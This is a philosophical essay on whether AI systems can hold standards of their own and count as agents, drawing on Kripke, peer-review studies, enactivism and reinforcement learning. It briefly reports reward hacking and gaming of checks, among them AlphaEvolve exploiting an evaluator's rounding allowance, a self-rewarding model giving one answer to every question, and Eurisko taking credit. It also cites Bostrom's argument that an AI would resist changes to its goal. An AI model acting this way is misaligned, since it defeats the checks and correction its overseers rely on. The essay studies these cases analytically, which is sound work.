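The key found in the cask proved that the tasters had been right before anyone agreed with them. Running an experiment can likewise show whether a prediction that it would work was right. But if later citations were the only evidence for a model's choice, a defender of the agreement view could say that the model had merely agreed early with future researchers. No comparable test can show whether a theorem about prime numbers matters more than one about knots. The agreement view is therefore more plausible for the importance of a question than for the soundness of a plan.

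A model might keep winning disagreements about plans without grasping why the winning plans were good. It might, for example, have noticed only that projects with modest aims usually succeed. Researchers could check this by changing one detail of a good proposal. Suppose a proposal for a drug trial assigns patients to the drug or a placebo at random, and the altered version has doctors give the drug to the patients who are already recovering. The wording can stay almost the same, but the trial no longer shows whether the drug works. A model that grasps the plan should reject the altered version and explain what is wrong with it. It should also keep the same verdict when only the style changes.

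## Do people judge by standards of their own, and could machines?

A model that rejected the altered drug trial and explained why would be using a standard it had learned from people, but so would a doctor, who learned hers from teachers and textbooks. We need to know in what sense anybody's standards are their own before we count a borrowed standard against machines.

### Plus and quus

A teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks a pupil to continue the series. The pupil should write 10, but countless rules fit any finite list, so it is hard to say what makes one of them the rule he is following. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke turned it into an argument about addition in 1982. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out Kripke's argument.

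Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called quus:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* ⊕ *y* = 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. Kripke agrees that the sceptic's suggestion is wild, but if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and he argues that nobody can find one. The instructions you learned, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, don't settle the matter, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. The answers you are disposed to give don't settle it either. You have no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and if you tend to forget to carry a digit, you are disposed to give a wrong answer.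 Your dispositions concern what you will say, so they can't determine what you ought to say, as meaning plus does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists the other facts that Kripke considers, including that you might be like a machine whose workings embody addition. Kripke replies that real machines are finite and break down. To tell a breakdown from correct working, we have to know which function the builder intended, and the sceptic asks what fixes such intentions.

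The CoinRun agent's behaviour on its training levels similarly fit more than one goal, and researchers settled which one it had by moving the coin. Kripke's sceptic would not be satisfied, because he can always invent another goal that fits both the old levels and the new ones. If he is right, there is always another goal that fits a person's behaviour too.

Kripke proposes, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we judge what someone means by comparing their answers with other people's, instead of looking for a fact inside that one person. We may say that a child means plus if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. If a grocer charges 5 for items costing 68 and 57, we stop saying that he means plus by "plus". On this view, nobody could have a language whose rules only she could ever check.

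If Kripke is right, what a person means is also judged by criteria that other people set. A language model that adds correctly would then seem to mean addition by "plus" as well. Kripke's defenders can reply that we do more than compare answers when we accept someone as a speaker, since we also rely on her, correct her and expect her to accept the correction. This is reasonable, but it makes the difference between people and machines depend on how they take part in a practice rather than on who set the standard.

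The community's past answers are finite too, so the sceptic can ask what the whole community means by "plus". Kripke describes only when people are entitled to say that somebody means plus, and he thinks there is no deeper fact to find. He does not say that 125 is correct because most people would give that answer, since then everyone could never make the same mistake. Many philosophers find his account inadequate, and Reiland's *Rule-Following II* surveys more recent answers. Some philosophers hold, for example, that meaning plus is a basic fact about a person that needs no explanation in other terms.

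### Changing a shared rule

People can also dispute the standards they inherit. Christian Goldbach counted 1 as a prime number when he wrote to Leonhard Euler about sums of primes in 1742. Mathematicians now exclude it, mainly so that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. If 1 were prime, 6 would be 2 × 3, but also 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3. The mathematicians who argued for the change gave a reason that others could check, and they cannot have been merely reporting common usage, because they were going against it.

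They corrected one inherited standard by appealing to another, which is that a good definition spares theorems awkward exceptions. A dog-show judge can do the same if she notices that a breed standard favours dogs that struggle to breathe. She can refuse to apply it and campaign for a new one, although she also learned from other people to care about animals' health.

A standard can arguably be a person's own even if she didn't invent it. She makes it hers by applying it to new cases, defending it, and giving it up when she finds a good enough reason. A machine could in principle do this too, but it would have to change its later judgements in response to a good argument against the standard, which is harder than producing the argument.

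### How reliable people's judgements are

If experts share standards, they should often agree. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence tested this as programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They sent about 170 of the 1,678 submitted papers to two separate committees, as they explain in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with more papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

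The committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers. They disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882, or 23.0 per cent. On average, each committee accepted 22.7 per cent. If they had chosen that share at random, they would have disagreed about

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 per cent

of the papers. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent for random choices. The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only 3 were on both lists.

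Many of these disagreements were about borderline papers. The organisers asked the people who had overseen the disputed reviews about the decisions. In 48 per cent of responses, they thought the paper could have gone either way. In 45 per cent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 per cent they thought the other committee was right. But in 24 cases, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Sometimes one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

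The two committees' average final scores had a correlation of 0.59. If each score is the sum of something both committees respond to and something peculiar to one of them, the shared part accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation. That part may not all reflect quality, because both committees might have preferred fashionable topics or fluent writing.

Authors overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance, typically putting them at 70 per cent when only about a quarter got in. Authors with one paper accepted and another rejected ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. The reviewers may have been wrong in some of those cases, but co-authors also disagreed with each other about a third of the time when ranking their joint papers.

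A person can judge unreliably and still have a standard. A reviewer who misses an error in a proof can recognise it when a colleague points it out, and will then want to change her score. Inconsistency alone should not count against machines either. When a model disagrees with an expert about a research proposal, the reason may partly be that experts disagree with each other about it.

Beethoven seems to have judged his own work well. *A quantitative analysis of Beethoven as self-critic* (Kozbelt, 2007) collected remarks he made in letters and conversations about 70 of his compositions. His favourable and unfavourable opinions matched three measures of the works' later success, and he was much more likely to be right as he got older. His comparisons of similar masterpieces mostly matched the judgments of modern experts and the number of recordings.

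The study counts an opinion as right if it agrees with what other people came to think. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because critics may have known Beethoven's opinions, and he may have given some of those opinions after learning how audiences had reacted. His pupil Carl Czerny reported that when audiences liked the Eighth Symphony less than the Seventh, Beethoven said this was because the Eighth was so much better. A measure based on popularity would probably count that opinion as a mistake, but Beethoven was clearly applying a standard of his own, whether or not he was right.

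### Creativity as trial and selection

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that people create by producing many ideas without knowing which will work, then keeping the good ones. He called this blind variation and selective retention. Dean Simonton has since developed the theory. If it is right, a composer's mind works somewhat like the program that searched for a line from Hamlet, though without a fixed target.

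In Simonton's version, creators can't tell in advance which ideas will succeed, so the share of a composer's works that succeed should stay about the same throughout a career, despite growing experience. Psychologists call this the equal-odds rule. *Creativity Over the Lifespan in Classical Composers* (Kozbelt, 2004) re-examines it. A success rate that rises with age would suggest that composers gain expertise. Beethoven's improvement as a critic fits the expertise view, but it doesn't refute blind variation, because he might have become better at choosing among his ideas without becoming better at producing them.

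Simonton also studied the 45 numbered sketches that Picasso made for his painting *Guernica*. He separated the figures in the sketches and asked people to arrange them in order of progress towards the finished work. Their arrangement suggested that Picasso had often backtracked. In one abandoned sketch, for example, a mother carries her dead child up a ladder. Simonton took the false starts as evidence of trial and error.

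Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, rejects this conclusion. Natural selection explains how a population becomes better adapted, so she doesn't see why backtracking should support a theory modelled on it. Her more important objection is that drawing one sketch changes the standard for the next. After Picasso drew the mother on the ladder, he had a different idea of what the figure could do and what the whole painting needed, so he could not judge the next sketch by quite the same criteria.

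In *Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity*, Gabora and Kauffman (2016) give an example of how Darwinian selection would work on ideas. Somebody has 30 ideas, ten each of types A, B and C. After a test of how well they work, the next batch contains 15 of type A, 5 of B and 10 of C, and after several more batches only type A is left. People usually have two or three ideas and pick the one that seems best, rather than letting one type outnumber the others.

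This is a good objection to treating the mind as a small copy of natural selection. But Gabora goes too far when she says that a creator never evaluates two ideas by the same criteria. Picasso could compare two old sketches by whatever standard he had that day. A changing standard also doesn't separate people from all machines. In novelty search, the results that score well change as the search runs, although the scoring formula stays the same. When a language model works through a problem in writing, it produces each step in response to the earlier ones, so its first attempt can change how it assesses the second.

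In novelty search, a new result changes the scores only by adding to the record of past results, whereas the sketch of the ladder could give Picasso a reason to want a different painting. Nobody knows whether a fixed rule in his brain also governed that change. Even if one did, he could still respond to what he had drawn in ways that no measure of distance between sketches would capture.

### Caring about getting it right

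Some philosophers think that no amount of revising would be enough unless the machine cared about the result. John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that "computers don't give a damn". His later essay *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998) explains what he thought people contribute, using the example of a chess player who sees what looks like a rook moving diagonally. She will look again, ask whether somebody has cheated and, if such things keep happening, stop regarding it as a game of chess. Haugeland thought that her commitment to making the pieces obey the rules is what makes her moves and mistakes count as chess moves and chess mistakes.

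In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, which requires a commitment to the world itself. In his view, a system capable of judgement would recognise that whether its representations are right depends on the things they represent, and would care when they were wrong.

AlphaEvolve's false solution to the geometry problem illustrates Smith's point. The search selected only for high scores, and it reached one by exploiting the evaluator's allowance for rounding errors. A mathematician who wanted to know whether the shape existed would have seen that she had found a fault in the test.

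But people exploit loopholes too, and an accountant bored by her job can still keep accurate books. Haugeland could answer that she needn't enjoy the work, as long as she won't let a false figure stand. If caring is a matter of what someone does, we can test a machine for it. For instance, we could see whether it reports a faulty test that would have given it full marks, and whether it keeps doing so when nobody has rewarded such reports. A critic who says that a machine could pass without really caring needs to explain what else caring consists of.

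### A body with something to lose

Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity of living things, offer an explanation. The philosopher Hans Jonas pointed out in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that an organism must keep replacing its own material to exist. Unlike a stone, an animal dies if it does nothing, so food and danger matter to the animal itself. Jonas argued that early theorists of self-guiding machines confused having a purpose with serving one. A homing torpedo, for example, corrects its course, but missing the ship is bad only for the people who fired it.

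Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-maintenance alone gives a system no way to treat one situation as better than another, because the system either survives or falls apart. It must also detect when it is nearing its limits and act before it reaches them. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned these ideas into two requirements for AI in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). An artificial system must produce and maintain its own identity, and it must regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay viable. A computer does not meet either requirement just by having cameras and wheels.

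Di Paolo had already tried part of this in an experiment published in 2000. He evolved simulated robots that moved towards lights and kept the activity of their artificial neurons within certain limits. If a neuron's activity went outside those limits, its connections began to change. He then swapped each robot's left and right light sensors, so that it turned away from the lights. In some robots, the connections kept changing until the robot approached the lights again, although none of its ancestors had faced such a swap. Having neural activity to keep stable helped these robots recover. But Di Paolo had chosen the limits, and crossing them did not threaten a robot's existence.

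The enactivist account explains well why a hungry animal cares about food. It is less helpful in explaining why a mathematician might care a great deal whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, since she will eat just as well either way. Enactivists usually answer that a person also maintains, and could lose, habits, skills and social roles. That is plausible, but it weakens the case for requiring a metabolism. If a mathematician's concern for proof can become independent of her need for food, a critic has to explain why a comparable concern could not develop in a system that never had that need. The robot that guards a sleeper until the 25th century, for example, can run out of fuel and fail, though it doesn't rebuild its own parts as a body does.

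### An estimate of one's own fitness

*Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality* (van Hateren, 2020) gives a more detailed proposal. Let *f* be an organism's fitness, meaning how likely it now is to survive and pass on its traits. Van Hateren suggests that a process inside the organism produces a number *x* that estimates *f*. The organism's behaviour and internal structure are always undergoing small random changes. A high *x* slows these changes, and a low *x* speeds them up.

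An organism doing well therefore tends to stay as it is, while one doing badly tries alternatives. Many of these will be worse, but trying them is better than staying the same and dying. In van Hateren's computer simulations with changing environments, organisms that adjusted their rate of change in this way outcompeted those whose rate was fixed at its best value.

The arrangement helps only if *x* is close to *f*. Fitness doesn't depend in the same way on being close to *x*, so van Hateren says that *x* is about *f*, not the other way round. To estimate well, the organism also needs separate parts of the process for things that affect its fitness, such as food and predators. These parts can be wrong, as when an animal takes a bush for a predator. Its state is then about a predator that isn't there.

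Unlike teleosemantic theories, this one doesn't rely on the past. If chance produced an exact copy of a living animal, the copy would have no history of selection, but its internal estimate would work the same way, so van Hateren thinks its thoughts would be about the same things as the original's. He also thinks that people can think about abstract things such as the number π only because they share a language, which gives each speaker a common usage to aim at. So even though his theory starts inside the organism, it implies that much of human thought is judged by a community's standards.

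Van Hateren admits that the estimating process is a conjecture without independent evidence. He denies intentionality to organisms simulated on a computer because they don't physically survive or reproduce. This restriction is hard to justify from his own argument. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning also helped it only when the estimate was accurate, and the real chance didn't depend on the estimate in the same way. He could reply that AlphaGo had nothing to gain from winning, but that would mean estimation makes a state about something only when the system has something to gain. An organism doesn't choose survival as its standard either, but the estimate is its own because the organism makes it for its own benefit.

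### Machines that revise their goals

Many writers on AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have argued that a rational machine would never change its final goal. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will foresee that changing that goal would mean fewer paperclips, so it will resist the change. Wolfhart Totschnig disagrees in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). Philosophers have traditionally used "autonomy" to mean the ability to decide one's own principles, while engineers use it to mean the ability to pursue a fixed goal without help. Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world could become autonomous in the philosophers' sense, because what a goal means to it depends on that understanding.

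Suppose engineers tell a machine to protect every person in a hospital. As it learns more, it has to decide whether the goal covers an embryo, or a brain-dead patient whose heart is still beating. It can't pick the answer that best serves the goal, because it is still deciding what the goal is. Totschnig's argument shows that a goal stated in general terms may need interpretation. It gives less reason to expect the goal to change if engineers define it by a precise formula, such as the number of matching characters in a string.

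Goals can also change without any such reflection. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Pei Wang distinguishes original goals, which come from outside, from derivative goals, which a system works out from its original goals and beliefs. In NARS, Wang's reasoning system, a derivative goal doesn't stay tied to the goal that produced it, because tracking every link would use too much time and memory. A man who starts saving to buy a house may keep saving for its own sake long after he has bought it. Wang calls this goal alienation and thinks it produced many human interests, such as art and games.

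Wang considers goal alienation inevitable in any truly intelligent system. That is a strong claim to base largely on the limits of memory, since a system might keep track of its few most important goals. And a goal that has drifted isn't necessarily one's own in the sense that matters for judgement. The man who can't stop saving may have no reason for it, and he has revised his standard only if he has considered what the money was for.

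### Systems that write their own tasks and rewards

Researchers have recently built systems that do some of this choosing for themselves. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao, Yiran Wu and colleagues trained a language model to write small programming problems and solve them. It might have to predict a program's output, for example, or find an input that would produce a given output. Another program ran the code to check the answers. If the model solved a problem in a share *s* of its attempts, the reward for having written that problem was

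1 − *s*

unless *s* was 0, in which case the reward was also 0. A problem that it solved a quarter of the time therefore earned 0.75, while one that it always solved or never solved earned nothing. The trained model did better overall on tests of mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of examples that people had selected.

The model chose its own problems, but people had decided that a good problem is a hard one that it can sometimes solve. Difficulty is a poor measure of how interesting a problem is. A long multiplication can be this hard without being worth doing, and the formula would reward it as highly as a problem that revealed a new method.

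In *R-Zero* (2025), Chengsong Huang, Wenhao Yu and colleagues went further and used no outside check on the answers. One model wrote questions, another answered each several times, and the software treated the most common answer as correct. The second model's scores on standard tests improved over three rounds of training. But as the questions became harder, the share of majority answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

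Sheikh Shafayat, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues found a worse result in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They rewarded a model for giving its own most common answer to each question. Its accuracy rose at first, but with enough training the model learned to give the same answer to every question, so its answers always matched.

Wittgenstein had imagined a similar case. A man writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation, and only his own impression tells him whether today's sensation is the same one. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so Wittgenstein concluded that we can't speak of "right" here. Once the model that rewarded its own agreement no longer had to meet outside criteria, its outputs stopped being answers to the questions. To be useful, a standard of one's own must make it possible to discover that one is wrong.

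The early gains from self-set rewards in such experiments don't show that a system has learned to judge anything. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues raised one model's score on a mathematics test by about 21 percentage points using random rewards, compared with 29 using rewards based on the correct answers. Random rewards contain no standard, so the training must have brought out abilities the model already had.

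### The rule for choosing rules

A critic can say that these systems only move the human criterion up a level. If a machine chooses its tasks, people wrote the formula for a good task. If it also chooses that formula, people wrote the rule for choosing formulas, and the highest rule still comes from people however many levels we add.

The same argument applies to people. A mathematician who revises a definition uses standards she learned from teachers, and she could learn them only because evolution had given her a brain that learns. Nobody chose the first standard she used to choose the others. Wittgenstein thought that if we needed a further rule to interpret each rule, we could never follow any, so at some point people simply act as their training and shared practice have taught them. Therefore, if the objection shows that machines lack standards of their own, it shows that people lack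 them too.

A system's standard may be only partly open to correction. In *Absolute Zero*, the training formula was fixed. A language model trained this way might write an excellent criticism of the formula, pointing out that hard problems can be dull, but the training software would keep applying the formula. People also have reactions they didn't choose and can't easily change, such as hunger, but they can act against even hunger for a reason, as hunger strikers do.

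Letting a model rewrite its reward wouldn't be enough, because the model might choose one that is easier to earn, much as Eurisko's rule got credit for other rules' discoveries. Researchers would have to check the revised standard against something the model couldn't alter. For example, they could let a model propose a new measure of a good mathematical problem, have it write problems using both the old and new measures, and see which set led mathematicians to more results they could use.

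## When is it right to call such a system an agent?

Even if people set the highest rule that a system follows, they can have good reason to call it an agent, depending on what they mean by the word. AI developers often use the word for any language model that can take several steps towards finishing a task, such as searching the web and then running code. Philosophers usually mean something stricter, though they disagree about what.

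A cat that scratches at a door to get in shows minimal agency, or goal-directed action. A nurse who halves a patient's dose because the drug is damaging his kidneys does more, since she acts for a reason and understands why it is a reason. If she carelessly halves the wrong patient's dose, she is also morally responsible, and people can fairly blame her and expect an explanation, whereas nobody thinks the cat did wrong by damaging the door. The fact that people chose the score used to judge a machine might count against describing it in one of these ways but not the others.

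### Functions and goals

A heart can do its job well or badly, but it isn't an agent. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this is because it has no goal, and that whether a machine has one depends on how it learned.

Butlin starts with AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, the software compared the network's answer for each picture with the correct label, then adjusted the weights to make that label more likely. A pattern of activity inside the network came to respond to pandas and to cause the output "panda". Dretske counts behaviour as action when learning has put an inner indicator in control of it, so by his standard AlexNet acts when it labels a panda. Butlin thinks this standard counts too much as action, because AlexNet performs the function of classifying pictures but pursues no goal.

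The label specified the correct answer, and AlexNet's answer had no effect on which picture came next. The network therefore couldn't learn to do something now because of what it would make possible later. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward doesn't specify the best action, and the system's action affects the situation it faces next. To do well, the system has to learn how to reach situations in which it can get more reward.

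Butlin explains this with Q-learning, a method that researchers used to train a network to play Atari video games at a human level. The system keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and *a*′ is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

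Suppose a game starts in a corridor with a coin and a key. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the game. Taking the key earns nothing, but it leads to a room with a chest, and opening the chest earns 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and for simplicity the system corrects each estimate by the whole error.

1. In the first game, it takes the coin. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so its estimate for the coin becomes 1.
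2. In the second game, it tries the key. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the key still looks worthless. It then opens the chest, and the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its estimate for the chest becomes 10.
3. In the third game, it tries the key again. The error is now 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for the key becomes 9.

From then on, the system prefers the key to the coin, although taking the key has never earned a point. (Programmers have to make it try other actions occasionally, or it would have stuck with the coin after the first game.)

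People chose the points and the discount factor *γ*. If *γ* were less than 0.1, the system would settle on the coin, because the discounted value of the chest would be less than 1. But nobody had to tell the system that the key was useful. It learned to take the key because doing so led to the chest, and Butlin calls this kind of behaviour instrumental. On his view, an agent is something that has learned to select its outputs through a process that is sensitive to their later effects and that promotes a certain kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions.

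This definition excludes some systems that look like agents. A program that calculates the best route through a maze can plan, but if its programmers supplied the map, it has learned nothing. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't qualify either, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. The search for a line from Hamlet is also excluded, because it always keeps the string that scores best now and has no way to learn which strings tend to lead to better ones.

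Butlin also denies agency to some exact imitations of agents. Engineers could record what the key-taking system does in every situation and train a classifier to reproduce that behavior. The classifier would take the key too, but Butlin says it isn't an agent, because its training only compared its outputs with the recorded ones.

This is the least convincing part of Butlin's account. As with the two scoring formulas for CoinRun, a different history need not produce different weights or different behaviour. Butlin can reply that history determines what counts as success, since the copy was trained to match the recording even where the recorded move was a bad one. That is a real difference between the systems, but it doesn't affect what either will do.

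In 2022, Butlin also argued that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. In training, the next word comes from the existing text no matter what the model predicted. When people use the model, its words become part of its input, but it has never learned to take advantage of this.

Training with rewards makes the answer less clear. Suppose raters score a model's whole reply. If we count the reply as one output, the model resembles the program choosing between slot machines. But if we count each word as an output, training may favour early words for what they make possible later in the reply.

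The case is clearer when developers reward a model for completing a long task. A model that earns a reward only when a program passes its tests may learn to read the error messages first, even though reading them earns no reward. The error messages play the same role as the key, so by Butlin's definition a model trained this way is an agent. His account requires a measure of success for the system to learn from, but people can supply that measure.

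### Acting for a reason

For the key, the Q-learning system stores only an estimate of 9, with no record that the key leads to the chest. Suppose the programmers empty the chest. In the next game, the system takes the key, opens the chest and lowers its estimate for the chest to 0. Its estimate for the key is still 9, so it takes the key once more before switching to the coin.

Another kind of system learns a model of the game, which records separately where each action leads and how much each result is worth. It searches ahead through possible sequences of actions and picks the most rewarding one. Once this system learns that the chest is empty, it can immediately work out that the coin is better. Dung notes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that psychologists test animals for the same ability by making a reward less attractive and seeing whether the animal still works for it.

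Butlin argued in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that systems that search ahead with a model may reasonably be said to act for reasons. They represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and choose it because of those facts.

Dung replies that Butlin has described a sophisticated way of controlling behaviour, but that this isn't enough for acting for reasons. When a woman picks up a cup, her brain calculates how to move her hand, but she can't reflect on those calculations and they aren't her reasons for picking it up. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it meets two conditions. It must have beliefs, which it can combine with one another and with different goals, and revise when it gets new evidence. It must also be able to consider its reasons *as* reasons, and endorse or reject them.

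Dung is right that a calculation about outcomes can guide behaviour without being anybody's reason. But the ability to reflect on reasons may be too much to require. A four-year-old who fetches her umbrella because it is raining has a reason, even if she has never considered whether it is a good one. Dung allows for this, since he says his conditions are enough for acting for reasons and leaves open whether there are simpler ways to act for reasons.

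The nurse grasps her reason more fully than the child does. She can say why damaged kidneys call for a lower dose, and she would raise the dose again if tests showed the kidneys had recovered. The system that stops pursuing an empty chest has a small part of this ability, because it responds when a fact stops counting in favour of an action, but it can't assess whether the points are worth having.

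A human-set criterion therefore threatens this kind of agency only indirectly. Like the dog-show judge, the nurse can follow a standard that others wrote and still act for a reason. A machine's inability to question its score counts against its agency more than the fact that people wrote the score.

### Goals that come from somebody else

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that advanced AI systems have minimal agency but thinks that the goals they pursue belong to people. Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It might learn warning signs that nobody had listed and set itself the sub-goal of getting the user to seek help. When the signs are unclear, it might overestimate the risk of self-harm. Popa argues that making sense of this requires knowing both how the software works and that its designers wanted to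 encourage people to seek help.

She contrasts this with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction have no designer. Even if scientists made artificial organisms that could reproduce, she would explain their reproduction by the aims of the research project. The scientists might have decided, for example, that letting the organisms breed was cheaper than building every generation.

Popa is right that a full explanation of the software has to mention its designers, but it doesn't follow that the goal is theirs and not the software's. A new employee may start trying to cut waste because her manager told her to, and cutting waste can still become her own goal. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people set most of the final goals of current AI systems, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go. But they don't think agency requires final goals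 to be set by someone else, since people and other natural agents can change their final goals as well as their plans.

A system can also pursue something other than what its designers want. CoinRun's developers wanted their agent to collect coins, but it ran to the right-hand end of the level. If its goal had to be the one people gave it, we would say that it was pursuing the coin very badly, which predicts its path less well than saying that it was pursuing the end of the level. Popa could call the mismatch a design failure, which correctly describes the developers' problem but leaves out what the agent was doing.

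Popa takes her conditions for minimal agency from *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, act in them on its own, and regulate its actions by some goal or norm. She thinks the norm can come from a machine's designers.

But Barandiaran and colleagues require more than this. They define agency as an autonomous organisation that adapts how it interacts with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. The norm therefore comes from the agent's own need to sustain itself, much as in Jonas's account of organisms. Their simplest example is a protocell, a primitive forerunner of a living cell. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from protocells to human autonomy and argues that self-maintaining systems make possible a distinctive kind of causation that involves goals and norms.

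By this definition, the mental-health software isn't an agent. Its owners might withdraw it if it gave bad advice, but giving good advice doesn't itself maintain the software.

Human origin doesn't disqualify a system under this definition. If biologists designed a bacterium to clean up oil spills, and it had to digest oil to stay alive, it would meet the definition as well as a natural bacterium does. A program with a randomly chosen score would still fail, as the mental-health software does. Barandiaran and colleagues say agency isn't restricted to living organisms, so a machine that had to keep rebuilding itself might qualify.

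Self-maintenance is an important difference between organisms and current machines. But if we reserve the word "agent" for self-sustaining systems, we will need another word for what the key-taking system does and AlexNet doesn't.

### Who answers for the harm

Popa's main concern is responsibility. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Their makers can't predict everything the machines will learn or check every step, so it seems unfair to blame the makers for what happens, and there may be nobody else to blame.

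Popa discusses three cases. A rover on Mars learns its own way of exploring and falls into a hole. A robot toy learns to entertain a child by racing around the flat, and runs into her. The mental-health software wrongly classifies a user as recovered, so it stops recommending help and he becomes ill again.

Popa thinks the gap appears only if we assume that somebody must have followed every operation inside the machine. Instead, we can compare what the machine did with what people built it to do, and with other norms it should have respected. Falling into a hole stops the rover exploring, so its engineers should add better sensors or send a second machine to help. The toy entertained the child, but not safely. Responsibility for the user's illness might be shared between the software's designers, the institutions that approved it and the doctors who thought it suitable for him. Even if nobody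 can read the code well enough to explain the mistake, people can still find out what the software was for.

This is a good account of who should put things right after a failure, but it doesn't settle whether anybody deserves blame. Popa agrees that people shouldn't be blamed for what they couldn't fully control. A careful company might have tested the toy for months without seeing it run at a child. The company could still owe the family compensation, as a careful owner might if his dog bit somebody.

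The dog's owner is responsible because he keeps the dog and can restrain it, while the dog can't understand that biting is wrong. This is true whether or not he gave the dog its goals. An employee who falsifies safety records on his manager's orders is pursuing a goal that somebody else set, but he is still responsible because he can understand why falsifying them is wrong and can refuse.

Whether a machine is responsible therefore doesn't depend on who set its goal. If a machine could grasp moral reasons and act on them, it would not automatically be excused because people had chosen its score. Popa is right that responsibility now stays with people, but the better reason is that nobody has shown that any current machine has this ability. Knowing that people chose the score still matters because it helps identify who should answer for the results.

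Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), argue that agency isn't a property of an AI model. Drawing on linguistic anthropology, they divide it into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise or blame from others for one's actions, and having rights and duties. Since nothing can be accountable on its own, they conclude that agency depends on social relations and can change with the observer or the law. California, for example, has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate.

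They examined six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control over behaviour, but only one included any form of accountability. They warn that this way of thinking makes "agency washing" easier, since a company that calls its product an agent may be able to shift blame onto the product. They also ask whether anybody would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return. They add that blaming an AI agent would achieve little because current models don't keep learning from what happens to them.

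This theory works better for responsibility than for goal-directed action. People can give a company legal duties, and they could create similar arrangements for machines. But the way people treat a system doesn't explain why it takes a key that earns no points. Even responsibility depends on more than treatment, since medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children, and the trials didn't make the pigs guilty. The warning about agency washing is still a good reason to keep the meanings of "agent" separate, because the fact that a product has a goal doesn't excuse the company that made it.

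### Describing agency by degrees

Dung thinks that a single yes or no leaves out too much, so he describes a system's agency along five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness** is the tendency to seek or maintain certain states in many different circumstances, so that attributing goals to the system helps to predict it.
- **Autonomy** is the ability to start acting without a prompt and to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
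- **Efficacy** is the ability to affect the world without somebody else's help.
- **Planning** is the ability to make choices that depend on one another over a long period, using what the system has learned about which steps lead where.
- **Acting for reasons** requires beliefs and, at its most developed, the ability to reflect on one's reasons. Dung calls this dimension "intentionality", which here doesn't mean the property of being about something.

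The table applies these dimensions to three systems: the genetic algorithm that searches for a line from Hamlet, a traditional chess engine that judges positions by rules its programmers wrote, and a 2026 language-model agent that can run code and use the web.

| Dimension | Genetic algorithm | Chess engine | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: approaches its target despite random errors | At least minimal: compares the positions its moves lead to | Higher: can try another method when one fails |
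| Autonomy | Very low: runs unaided but learns nothing | Low: replies to moves using built-in rules | Mixed: needs a task from a person but relies heavily on learning |
| Efficacy | None beyond its own strings | Low: acts on a virtual board | Moderate: can change files and use websites, often under supervision |
| Planning | None: keeps whatever scores best now | Looks far ahead, but hasn't learned to | Some: can complete tasks with many steps |
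| Acting for reasons | None | None | Disputed |

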